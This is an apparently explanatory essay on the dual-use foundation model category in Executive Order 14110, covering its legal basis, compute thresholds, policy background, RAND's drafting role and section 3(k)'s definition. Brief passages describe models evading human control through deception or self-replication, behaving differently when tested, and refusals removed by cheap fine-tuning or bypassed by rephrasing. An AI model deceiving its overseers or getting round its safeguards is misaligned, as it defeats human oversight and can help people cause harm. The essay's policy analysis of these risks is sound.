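# Dual-use foundation models in Executive Order 14110: how the United States made a class of AI models a national security category

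## What the order did and the terms needed to follow it

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", on October 30, 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. Most of the order gave tasks to federal agencies, but a short passage, section 4.2, applied to private companies. It instructed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", the order's term for a large, general AI model with abilities that could seriously threaten security. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report that as well. The order left the exact criteria to Commerce. Until Commerce set them, the requirement covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data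 were mainly biological sequences such as DNA.

Section 4.2 only required a company to report to the government on its training plans, who held the finished model and how they guarded it, and what its own tests had found. The company did not need permission under this section to train or release a model, and a bad result on a safety test would not have stopped it from doing either.

### What an executive order can do

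An executive order is a written instruction from the president, usually to officials who work under him. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute grants a general power to issue them, but presidents have issued them since George Washington asked his department heads for a clear account of their affairs. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, an introduction for members of Congress, that an order has legal force only if it rests on the president's own powers under Article II of the Constitution or on a power Congress has delegated to him.

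The leading case arose in 1952, when President Harry Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep a strike from halting production during the Korean War. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them. It held that no statute or clause of the Constitution allowed the seizure, and that Truman had in effect tried to make law himself. Courts now rely mostly on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who ranked presidential acts by their relation to Congress. A president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the act and weakest when the act goes against Congress's will. Between the two is a "zone of twilight", where Congress has been silent.

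A president can tell the Secretary of Labor to write a report on automation without much legal trouble, because the secretary is his subordinate, but he needs a statute to make a private company hand over its records. Biden used the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry, and demand information from it, for national defense. According to Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023), Trump had also used the act, to control exports of medical goods during the COVID-19 pandemic. A neighboring part of section 4.2, which aimed to make cloud-computing companies report foreign customers who trained large models, relied instead on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

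The order's text shows other limits. It could not supply money, so its provisions depended on funds that Congress had appropriated. It gave nobody a right to sue the government for failing to carry it out. Its definition of "agency" excluded independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, so it only "encouraged" them to act. As Richards explains, a later president can also generally revoke any order he disagrees with. A law would have been much harder to undo, but Congress had not agreed on one. *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives that as the reason the administration fell back on executive power.

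### The order as a whole

Little of the order concerns its compute threshold. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) fills 36 pages, and the passage in section 4.2 that creates the reporting duty and sets the interim numbers fits on one of them. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 actions for over 50 federal entities across eight policy areas. Security came first, and even there the reports from developers were one of 27 requirements, alongside others such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and labeling AI-generated images. The remaining sections covered visas for AI researchers and a shared computing resource for scientists; workers whom AI might displace or monitor; discrimination in sentencing, public benefits and tenant screening; patients, passengers and students; personal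 data that agencies buy from brokers; the government's own use of AI and its hiring; and diplomacy. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classes the order as applying mainly to government rather than to the private sector, which is a fair description of the order as a whole but not of section 4.2.

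### Models, weights and operations

The AI models at issue are very large mathematical functions. The computer converts a user's text into numbers, multiplies and adds them with a great many stored numbers called parameters, and produces a prediction of what text should come next. To set the parameters, developers start with more or less random values, run the model on a passage with the next word hidden, measure how far off the prediction was, and adjust every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved it. They repeat this across an enormous body of text. The final values are the model weights, although in practice people use "parameters" and "weights" almost interchangeably, and the order defines a weight as a kind of parameter.

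A foundation model is one that developers train on broad data and that they or others can adapt to many tasks. The same model can summarize a contract and debug software, while a program trained only on chest X-rays can do little except read them. A foundation model's developers may not know everything it can do when they release it.

The weights matter to security officials because they are, for most purposes, the model. Anyone who copies the files containing them can run the model on their own machines, where no company can monitor its use. They can also train it further, which may remove the developer's safeguards. Some developers keep their weights secret, while others publish them for anyone to download, and models of the second kind are said to have open weights.

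Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It rises with the number of parameters, since each one needs adjusting, and with the amount of data. The order counted both integer operations, which use whole numbers, and floating-point operations, which use numbers stored as digits and an exponent, as in 6.02 × 10^23. Its threshold was 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. If all eight billion people on Earth did one operation every second, reaching that total would take about 400 million years.

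The order's threshold for a model was a total of 10^26 operations, and its threshold for a computing cluster was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. The total is easy to confuse with the rate. A cluster that just met the second threshold and ran at its peak throughout would reach the first in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs take longer because they fall well short of the theoretical peak.

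The last technical term is red-team testing. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a law firm's note on the promises the companies made that July, defines it as simulating possible attacks or misuse to work out how to prevent them. A tester might ask a model for help growing a dangerous pathogen, phrase the request fifty different ways, and have a biologist judge how much the answers would help a beginner. The order's definition was wider, covering discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behavior as well as deliberate misuse. Red-teaming is better at proving that a danger exists than at ruling one out, because a team that finds nothing may have tried the wrong things.

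### "Dual use" before AI

The term "dual use" is much older than the order. It comes from export control, where it describes goods and technologies with both civilian and military applications. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives sensors, lasers and avionics (aircraft electronics) as examples. All three fall under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement through which about forty states coordinate their export controls. A laser, for instance, can cut sheet metal in a car factory or guide a weapon. To keep civilian trade open while controlling who can buy such goods, governments list them and require a license to export them to certain buyers or countries.

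The lists work because they describe things people can measure. Whether a laser needs a license may depend on its wavelength and power, and the manufacturer can look up both before signing a contract.

Biden's order borrowed the term "dual-use" and changed what it covered. Section 3(k) defines a dual-use foundation model by whether it could do dangerous things well, regardless of whether it has a military customer. The older rules apply when an exporter wants to ship something abroad, but section 4.2 applied even to a company that trained a model in the United States and never sold it. Some of the older sense remained, since the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in the Commerce Department, which ended up collecting the reports, also runs American export controls.

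### The main dates

The category had a short life, and the events on either side of it matter almost as much as the order.

- July 21, 2023: Seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to protect unreleased model weights. The announcement, which survives in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), added that an executive order was on its way. Paul Scharre, of the think tank CNAS, called the commitments a valuable first step in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), but one that had to lead to binding rules.
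- October 30, 2023: Biden signed the order. Roll Call described it as codifying the July commitments, which is true only in part. Section 4.2 made companies disclose their test results and their security measures. It did not turn the promises themselves into law.
- January 26, 2024: BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models, two days before the order's deadline. Three days later the administration announced, in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), that it had used the DPA to compel reports from the developers of the most powerful systems.
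- September 2024: BIS proposed to replace the one-off survey with reports every quarter. Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) posted the proposal on September 9, and the text appeared in the Federal Register (2024) two days later, with a month for public comment.
- January 20, 2025: Trump revoked the order on the day he took office. In the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) it is one entry in a list of 78 revoked actions, between an order on vaccination requirements for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. Because part of the order had relied on emergency powers, Trump also notified Congress, in a letter of March 17 that forms the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 119-28* (2025).
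- June 2, 2026: Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a new federal category, the "covered frontier model", with a classified test of cyber capability to decide which models belong to it.

Within three years, two presidents who agreed on little else about AI each decided that the government needed a name for the models it was worried about. In 2023 the worry was that a model might help a beginner make a biological weapon, or might find security holes in software faster than anyone could fix them. To act on that worry, the government needed a category clear enough for a company's lawyer to tell whether the company had to file a report, and for an official to tell whom to ask for one. Such a category is easier to define for a laser, whose maker can look up its wavelength, than for a model, whose capabilities are much harder to establish, especially before it has been trained.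 The order required companies to report some models that early.

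## Choosing what to govern: uses of AI or the model itself

A government can make rules about what people do with AI, such as screening job applicants or aiming a missile. It can also make rules about the model itself, before anyone has decided how to use it. Most of what the federal government wrote about AI between 2019 and 2021 concerned uses, whereas Section 4.2 of the order covered models.

### Washington's AI policy from 2019 to 2021

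In *Executive Order 13859*, Trump (2019) set out a plan to keep the United States ahead in AI research and deployment. He told agencies that fund research to give AI priority in their budgets, open more of their data and models to outside researchers, and give AI work a larger share of government supercomputers. He also told agencies that pay for fellowships to favor AI in those programs. The order defined "artificial intelligence" as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", which, read literally, excludes models that companies built with their own money.

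That order treats computing power as something the government should make more widely available. In 2023, a developer's use of a great deal of it became a reason for the government to ask questions. Michael Kratsios, who later ran the White House science office, recalled in CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* that ChatGPT did not exist at the time of the earlier order, and that most people who thought about AI were not thinking about chatbots.

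The 2019 order also gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and reviews their regulations, 180 days to write guidance on regulating AI applications. The final version took 21 months. Vought (2020), in *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, told agencies to avoid a "precautionary approach" that would hold AI to an impossibly high standard. Agencies should instead compare the risk from an AI system with the risk from whatever it would replace. For example, a regulator assessing software that reads mammograms would consider how many tumors radiologists miss. Agencies should not prescribe technical specifications, because the technology would change too quickly. If existing rules were good enough, they could do nothing or run a pilot program.

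Vought limited the guidance mainly to "narrow" AI, meaning systems that learn specialized tasks. Six months earlier, OpenAI had introduced GPT-3, a language model that could draft an essay, translate a paragraph and write simple code. GPT-3 did not fit neatly into a division of AI into narrow and general, because it was not specialized but was still a long way from artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a system that could match people across most intellectual work.

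The same difficulty appears in *Executive Order 13960* (Trump, 2020), issued two weeks later, which set nine principles for civilian agencies' own use of AI and required them to inventory those uses each year. An agency that found a use at odds with the order had to fix it or retire it. One principle required agencies to apply an AI system consistently "with the use cases for which that AI was trained". An agency can follow that rule with a program trained to spot fraudulent benefit claims, but the rule is much harder to follow with a foundation model, whose developers trained it to predict text and left others to decide how to use it. The order did not apply to defense and national security systems, or to research and development.

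A separate body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), covered AI and national security from 2019 to 2021. Its executive director, Bajraktari, wrote in *Letter from the Executive Director* that Congress had given it the mission of maintaining the American advantage in AI. The fifteen commissioners, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, concluded that the United States was in danger of losing that advantage to China within a decade. NSCAI's *Final Report*, published in March 2021, is largely a program for preventing that loss.

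The commissioners wanted the armed forces to be "AI-ready" by 2025, with a common digital infrastructure, faster purchasing, a workforce that understood software, and the retirement of weapons unsuited to the new kind of war. They thought the shortage of technical staff was the greatest obstacle, and proposed an academy to train digital civil servants and a civilian reserve corps. They also proposed doubling federal spending on non-defense AI research each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, staying at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips, and creating a White House council under the vice president to coordinate the strategy.

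The commission took safety seriously, but mostly as a condition of adoption. Under the heading of "justified confidence", it warned that if AI systems failed in unpredictable ways, commanders would not adopt them and Congress would not fund them. It opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons as neither feasible nor in American interests at the time, but urged the government to affirm publicly that only humans could authorize the use of nuclear weapons. These concerns are about equipment that the government would buy and operate, and a commercial model that anybody could use from home raises different ones.

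The commission said little about general AI. The term "artificial general intelligence" does not appear in the report's executive summary, which opens by saying that AI "is not a single technology breakthrough" like a stealth bomber. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), from that January, says that "some current AI systems are narrow and brittle" and presents adoption as the hard part. In the draft, the commissioners expected dangerous AI to be cheap, whereas Section 4.2 was later aimed at the most expensive models in the world. They thought many military and criminal applications would need "only modest resources and good, but not great, expertise", and pointed to deepfake software that anyone could download and to the drones Azerbaijan had used against Armenia in 2020.

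### What speaks for each choice

When a bank uses AI to decide who gets a mortgage, its regulator already knows lending, discrimination in lending is already illegal, and a rejected applicant can complain. It hardly matters whether the software is a foundation model or a spreadsheet. A rule written for the model would be a clumsy way to protect the applicant, since the same model may also be helping a student with chemistry homework. Vought's instruction to compare AI with what it replaces makes good sense here, because the AI's decisions can be compared with how the bank made them before.

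Congressional critics of the order argued for governing uses of AI rather than the models themselves. At a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives, one member said Congress should close gaps where existing law failed to cover an AI application, citing a bill to ensure that people who distributed non-consensual pornography could not escape prosecution because AI had altered it. The member added that Congress had not authorized the administration to "regulate AI differently than other technologies". A practical argument for this approach is that harms from a use tend to leave evidence, so a regulator can see whether a rule is working.

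Suppose a model is very good at finding security holes in software. A person who uses it to break into a hospital's computers is not a regulated business, will not announce the plan, and may live abroad. The break-in is already a crime, so there is no gap in the law to close. Before the attack, the government can identify only the company that built the model. If the government waits for a harmful use to appear, thousands of people may already have the model with no way to take it back, particularly if someone has published or stolen the weights.

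There were also far fewer developers than users. Seven companies signed the first White House commitments, while their models were used in every industry. The developers also knew things the government did not, a point Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University professor who became Biden's special adviser on AI, made in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), the transcript of a public interview. The Defense Department had paid for much of the early work on nuclear weapons, spaceflight, microprocessors and the internet, so officials understood those technologies and could shape them. Private companies had paid for the new AI models. Buchanan thought this was good on the whole, but it left the government with less knowledge and very little control over what the companies produced. That is a decent argument for requiring companies to report to the government, but it does not justify requiring them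 to ask permission.

Governing the model is difficult because a capability does not always lead to harm. A model that can explain how a virus spreads may help a nurse or a terrorist, and how much it helps the terrorist depends on whether he can get past the safeguards, what he already knows, and whether he can work in a laboratory. An official judging the model before release has to guess at all of this. The official may also miss a cheap, specialized program that does more damage, which was roughly the commission's concern. A category based on models can burden people who have done nothing dangerous, including developers who publish open weights and cannot monitor their users. Large companies can handle the paperwork more easily than small ones, so critics suspected the large companies of welcoming it.

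The choice between governing uses and governing models therefore depends largely on whether existing regulators can reach the people who might do harm. They can reach nearly all of them in mortgage lending but almost none in biological weapons, where a single failure could do great harm. It seems reasonable to govern AI in mortgage lending mainly through rules about its uses, and to want some earlier warning about biological weapons. A government can use both methods, and the order did. The dispute in 2023 was over whether to add rules about models to the existing rules about uses, which few people in the administration proposed dropping.

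### How the model became the object

Buchanan changed his mind before any of the famous chatbots appeared. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, he dated the change to between 2018 and 2020, when researchers worked out the "scaling laws", which describe how a model's errors shrink as its developers increase its size, data and training compute. A 2020 paper by Dario Amodei and others who later founded Anthropic quantified the pattern, and GPT-3 suggested that large investments would produce more capable models. That summer, Buchanan argued in *Foreign Affairs* that American officials focused too much on data and too little on computing power.

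If larger training runs dependably produced more capable general models, as the scaling laws suggested, an official could expect a future model to be dangerous without knowing who would use it or for what. The laws did not predict which abilities would appear or when, and a lower average error at predicting text does not by itself mean skill at making pathogens. But they gave people a reason to monitor training runs, which the 2020 guidance had not.

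Buchanan entered the White House in 2021 with a small group who shared this outlook. Their first major result came on October 7, 2022, weeks before ChatGPT appeared, when the administration restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. According to ChinaTalk, Buchanan maintained that nobody needed to believe in AGI to support the controls, because the government's stated reason, the use of such chips in nuclear weapons work and codebreaking, was enough to justify them.

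Another part of the White House, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, was working on uses of AI. During the same period it published the non-binding *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, an effort led by Alondra Nelson. Buchanan told CSIS that the 2023 order took much of the blueprint's vision and made it concrete. So when ChatGPT arrived in November 2022, the administration already had people who cared about AI in housing and hiring and others who cared about computing power and China, and the order included some of both groups' concerns.

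After the release of ChatGPT and, in March 2023, OpenAI's stronger GPT-4, millions of people could see one system answer legal questions, write code and compose poetry, which made a general model much easier to explain to a politician. President Biden also wanted to move early because, according to Fortune (2023), he believed the government had dealt with social media too late and that young people's mental health was suffering as a result. Barack Obama also took part. Good Morning America's *Obama helped President Biden draft AI executive order* quotes an aide on the meetings where the former president pressed AI executives about national security, bias and discrimination.

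The companies' July 2023 commitments were an important intermediate step. Where they dealt with particular models, they applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, including GPT-4. The companies promised to test whether such models could help with biological weapons and what cyber capabilities they had. The White House was already sorting models by how capable they were instead of by who would use them. Buchanan later said, in a podcast carried by Audioboom, that the order "built on" the commitments.

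The fullest public argument for governing models appeared the same month. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper by Markus Anderljung and more than twenty colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies, proposed special rules for "frontier" models, meaning highly capable foundation models that might have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The paper gave three reasons why ordinary regulation of uses would work poorly for these models. Dangerous abilities can emerge without the developer intending or noticing them. Developers have trouble making a released model reliably refuse to do harm. Models also spread, through publication, theft or imitation, to people whom nobody can supervise. The paper called for safety standards, registration and reporting to help regulators anticipate developments, and some means of enforcement, possibly including licenses.

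The order's reporting duty resembles the middle part of that proposal, requiring developers to provide information but not to obtain licenses. The paper shows that the idea was circulating in a developed form more than three months before Biden signed the order. The resemblance does not prove that White House staff copied the paper, since many of the same people were talking to each other by then and reporting is an obvious requirement. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft scientist who co-wrote the paper, had also sat on the 2019–2021 commission.

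Buchanan's recollections warrant some caution because he was describing a policy he had helped make, after events had, in his view, proved him right. He also gives more detail about the chip controls than about section 4.2, and in the CSIS interview he declined to say what his colleagues had been thinking in 2022. Still, he had published his views on computing power before he took office, so he did not invent them afterward. There is less documentation of how a conviction about chips and China became a duty on American companies, which is the part people have fought over.

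### RAND's part in the drafting

In December 2023 Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a research organization that had long worked for the Pentagon, had played a central part in writing the order's reporting requirements. The report matters mainly because of who funded RAND. According to DailyAI's summary, *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023), RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy for work on AI and biosecurity. Open Philanthropy was funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and had close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good. Many of the movement's members regard advanced AI as a possible threat to human survival.

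The personal connections were close. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had been one of the 2019–2021 commissioners and had then worked on technology and national security in the Biden White House. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* repeats Politico's observation that Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, had worked with Matheny at the White House before both joined RAND.

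Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the matter in a September 2024 letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The letter reads like an opposition document. Cruz mainly argued that the administration wanted to use AI policy to censor Americans, but he did not show how the reports section 4.2 required on training, weights and test results would let anyone remove a post. The letter is more useful on RAND's involvement. Cruz cited Politico for the claim that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4. He added that the order contained all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee on September 19, 2023.

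That last point is weak because Alstott testified less than six weeks before Biden signed the 36-page order, when much of the drafting must have been well advanced. RAND may have put its ideas into the order, Alstott may have been recommending in public what the administration already intended to do, or both.

RAND did not deny helping with the order. Its spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, told Politico that RAND exists to do research and share it with policymakers. According to the Senate Commerce Committee letter, RAND described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. A RAND spokesperson later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, which is consistent with Politico's report because that report was about Alstott and other staff. The disagreement is over how much text RAND supplied and how much of it stayed in the order, and only the drafts would settle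 that.

*Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (Washington Examiner, 2026) uses records released that year under the Freedom of Information Act to show that Matheny, while in the White House, had earlier hired Buchanan to help with AI policy. The two had worked together at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Matheny had founded with money almost entirely from Open Philanthropy. Buchanan was hired under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow staff from universities. Georgetown kept paying his salary, and the government reimbursed the university. The article also notes that Moskovitz had been a major early investor in Anthropic, which later supported the chip controls.

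Buchanan replied that he had followed the law and the ethics rules and taken instructions only from the president and his senior aides. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The records show how Buchanan got his job, but they are not evidence about RAND's drafting. Matheny left the White House in June 2022, sixteen months before the order. The Washington Examiner conceded that donors often support people who already agree with them.

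The connections help explain why this idea, among the many about AI then circulating in Washington, had advocates in the right offices. A fairly small group of people had thought about highly capable general models for years, several of them had the same funder, and they had proposals ready when the White House wanted them quickly. It is less clear that the companies got what they wanted. The duty to report fell on the largest developers, including Anthropic, and not on their smaller rivals. The suspicion that it would protect the largest developers assumes that the government might later extend the category to smaller models or attach heavier duties to it. That was possible, but Biden's order did neither.

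### The two periods compared

The table sets the documents of 2019–2021 beside section 4.2, leaving out the rest of the 2023 order.

| | 2019–2021 | Section 4.2 of the 2023 order |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Applications of AI, agencies' own systems, and the research and industry behind them | General models with dangerous abilities, and the largest computing clusters |
| Feared harm | Falling behind China; enemies who use AI; unreliable or unfair systems that lose public trust | A model that helps someone make a weapon or attack computer systems; theft of its weights |
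| Lever | Research money, training, principles for agencies, guidance to regulators, export controls | Compulsory reports from companies |
| Responsible agency | OMB for guidance, each regulator in its own field, the Pentagon and intelligence agencies for theirs | The Commerce Department, through BIS |

In *Executive Orders on AI*, a critical brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, Mehra (2025) calls Trump's first two orders "measured" and Biden's "expansive and interventionist". She has a point about compulsion, because neither of Trump's orders made private developers hand over anything. Buchanan instead spoke of a "light touch" and told CSIS that the Biden administration had made no AI regulation. That is hard to reconcile with a mandatory report, even if section 4.2 demanded nothing else. But the contrast in the table simplifies the history.

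The earlier documents already treated AI technology as something to control. In 2019, Trump ordered a plan, which officials could classify, to protect American AI from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations". The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence went further, calling AI "the quintessential 'dual-use' technology" and recommending tighter export controls, closer screening of foreign investment, and joint restrictions with allies on the equipment for making advanced chips. The administration's chip controls of October 2022 followed similar reasoning. The commission also wanted biosecurity to become a top priority, so the fear of engineered disease predates ChatGPT.

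The commission and section 4.2 did differ on where the danger came from. Export controls keep American technology away from a foreign rival, on the assumption that it is safe enough at home. The order's category allowed for the possibility that an American company could create a security problem by training a model in America for American customers. The commission says little about this possibility in its executive summary. It worries there about stolen know-how and enemies with AI, and asks the government to buy more AI from the companies that Biden's order later asked to report.

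The 2023 order as a whole departed much less from earlier policy than section 4.2 did. Its many provisions on uses of AI covered the same subject as Vought's work, even where he would have disliked the instructions. Buchanan told CSIS that the order contained "some national security, but not a ton". His interviewer, Gregory Allen, mentioned an expert who found the order and the AI Bill of Rights so unlike Biden's later national security memorandum on AI that different administrations might have written them. That expert apparently grouped the 2023 order with the documents about rights and applications. Allen himself thought AI had been a fairly bipartisan issue in the first Trump administration, and noted that Trump's orders had also dealt with safety and technical standards.

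The category also does not depend on whether a model is AGI. The definition never uses the term, and a model could meet it while failing at a great deal of ordinary work. CNAS (2023) quoted the definition within days of the order and linked it to models such as GPT-4. Buchanan explained the administration's interest in general-purpose systems to CSIS "without getting into the AGI discussion".

He was more forthcoming after leaving office. In an interview excerpted in *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, he told Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* that the administration had been "building a foundation for something that was coming" and would not arrive during its time in office. Some officials, then, expected models far beyond GPT-4 and wanted a system in place before they appeared. A colleague who thought AGI was science fiction could also support the category because he was worried about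 hackers. The drafters could not use an expectation about the future as a legal test, so they had to use size, training and abilities to describe a kind of model that did not yet exist.

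## Defining a dual-use foundation model

Section 3(k) of the order defines a dual-use foundation model in two sentences. The first lists five requirements, and the second keeps a model in the category even if its developer has added safeguards. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later copied the definition into its proposed reporting rule, where it listed the requirements as lettered items joined by "and", so a model had to meet all five.

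### The five requirements

| Requirement | What someone has to look at | When the developer can know |
|---|---|---|
| Broad training data | The contents of the data | Before training |
| Self-supervision, "generally" | The training method | Before training |
| At least tens of billions of parameters | The model's design | Before training |
| Applicable in a wide range of contexts | What people can usefully do with the model | Roughly before, better after |
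| High performance at seriously risky tasks | Tests of dangerous abilities, and an opinion about the harm | After training, and then only in part |

Data, training method and parameter count are facts about how a company builds a model, but nobody can judge with much confidence whether the model is dangerously good at something until it exists. Section 4.2 therefore covered companies developing "potential" dual-use foundation models, so a company could have to report before it knew whether its model would be dangerous.

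Much of the order's definition came from Stanford researchers, who coined the term "foundation model" in 2021. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook on legal definitions of AI, quotes their original definition, which already mentioned broad data, self-supervision and a wide range of tasks. The order's drafters added the requirements for a minimum size and dangerous abilities. According to the *Glossary* from NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, AI researchers use "foundation model" without any such minimum, and not every foundation model has dual-use abilities.

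The order does not define "broad". Text from across the web surely qualifies and a collection of chest X-rays does not, but a library of every biology paper ever published might or might not qualify. Self-supervision means training on data that already contain the answers, such as the next word of a passage. Because the definition includes the word "generally", a company could hardly avoid the category by using another method for part of the training.

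The minimum size is also inexact. A model with 7 billion parameters falls below it and one with 70 billion meets it, but 12 billion is debatable. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word, and the order does not specify whether to count all of them.

A model must meet every requirement in section 3(k) to fall under the definition. A very large model trained only on protein sequences is therefore excluded, however dangerous it is, because its training data is not broad. A very large general model is also excluded if it is no more than mediocre at every harmful task. The interim compute trigger in section 4.2 did not depend on these requirements, and it covered some biological models that would fail the broad-data requirement.

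### Tasks that pose a serious risk

In *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) describe the last requirement as a capability threshold combined with a risk threshold. A model that beats every grandmaster at chess fails the risk threshold, and one that gives useless instructions for making nerve gas fails the capability threshold, so neither meets the requirement. Bullock and colleagues found that the order mentions risk directly, unlike the European Union's AI Act and a vetoed California bill. A definition that mentions risk can exclude a very capable model that is demonstrably safe, but risk is even harder to measure than capability.

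One of the order's three examples is a model that makes it much easier for people without expertise to design, make, obtain or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Because the example concerns non-experts, a model that saves a professional virologist a week of work would not fit it, though it might fit the more general wording that precedes the examples. Help with buying a controlled chemical or spreading a finished agent would count, as would help with the science.

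Another example is a model that enables powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an intruder into a computer system. It has to work against many kinds of target. A model that writes persuasive scam emails or can break into only one brand of router does not match this description.

The remaining example is a model that permits "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The order does not specify who would do the evading. NTIA took it to be the AI system itself, and mentioned that a system might also evade control by making copies of itself (self-replication).

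Deception by the model itself was a new kind of dual-use danger. Ranjit Singh's entry on the order, in the handbook by Adams and colleagues, gives the usual examples: fertilizers that can become chemical weapons, nuclear power, the genetics of viruses, and tools for breaking into networks. In each case, a person misuses something useful. A model that hides its actions from its supervisors could do harm even if nobody was trying to misuse it. It would also be harder to inspect. A laser's wavelength stays the same during an inspection, but a model capable of deception might behave differently when tested.

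Officials and analysts were unsure how seriously to take this risk. NTIA called it "as-yet speculative" and thought that real harm would probably require abilities beyond those of the systems then known. Paul Scharre, in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2023), an annotated copy of the order, called all three dangers "somewhat speculative" but added that the best models already showed early signs of such abilities. Both were judging the models of their time, so later tests of stronger models are better evidence.

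The words "such as" before the examples leave the list open. A model that could set off a banking panic might pose a serious risk to national economic security, and section 3(k) does not rule it out. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards agency, used this flexibility in its voluntary draft guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). They also covered models that produce sexual images of children, or of real adults without their consent, and NIST described the scope as consistent with section 3(k). NIST loosened the definition a little when restating it, changing "pose" to "can pose" in the phrase about serious risk and dropping "national" before economic security and public health.

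That reading seems too broad, even though such images do terrible harm to the people in them. Courts often read a general phrase in light of the examples attached to it, and the order's examples are about weapons, hacking and loss of control. NIST's list of misuse scenarios includes weapons and hacking but omits loss of control. The omission makes sense in guidelines about deliberate misuse, but it also shows how poorly loss of control fits with the other two examples.

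### A phrase from 2001

The drafters took the list of things at risk from a law Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection* defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that losing them would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. Section 3(k) repeats the statute's wording for these interests exactly, including "any combination of those matters". The borrowing was almost certainly deliberate, since the order also adopts the statute's definition of critical infrastructure a few lines earlier.

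The drafters replaced "debilitating" with "a serious risk," which is a lower and less definite standard. "Debilitating" describes how bad the damage would be, whereas "a serious risk" could mean a small chance of a catastrophe or a good chance of something milder.

The two definitions also differ in the risk they address: a power grid is critical because of the harm its failure would cause, while a model is dual-use because of the harm it might cause when it works well. Officials can inspect a power grid in person, yet nearly 25 years after the law passed, a Congressional Research Service (2026) report on infrastructure security still listed defining and identifying critical infrastructure among four areas of enduring concern. The order's definition gained respectability from this familiar wording, but the wording had not settled hard cases about infrastructure.

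### A chatbot that refuses

Suppose a company trains a general model with 200 billion parameters on text from the web. In early tests, the model guides people with no laboratory experience through growing a dangerous pathogen, well enough to alarm the biologists watching. The company then trains the model to refuse such requests and adds a filter that blocks questions about pathogens, so customers who ask are refused.

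The model behind the finished chatbot is still a dual-use foundation model, even though the chatbot no longer appears to "exhibit" the dangerous ability. Under the second sentence of section 3(k), a model meets the definition even if it has technical safeguards that try to stop users from exploiting an unsafe capability. The model would also qualify without that sentence, because the definition includes any model that "could be easily modified to exhibit" the ability. Scharre explained this phrase in CNAS's annotations by comparing costs. Training a foundation model can cost tens of millions of dollars, but further training to change its behavior may cost a few hundred, and that can be enough to remove the refusals. Sometimes an attacker can get around the refusals without modifying the model. NIST warned that models trained to decline harmful requests will often comply if someone rephrases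 the request or adds text to it.

The order's other definitions support this reading. An "AI model" is one component of an information system, while an "AI system" includes any software that uses AI. The company's filter is part of the chatbot system, and the refusal training is in the model's weights. The safeguards sentence covers both, so the company cannot avoid the definition by moving its protections from one to the other.

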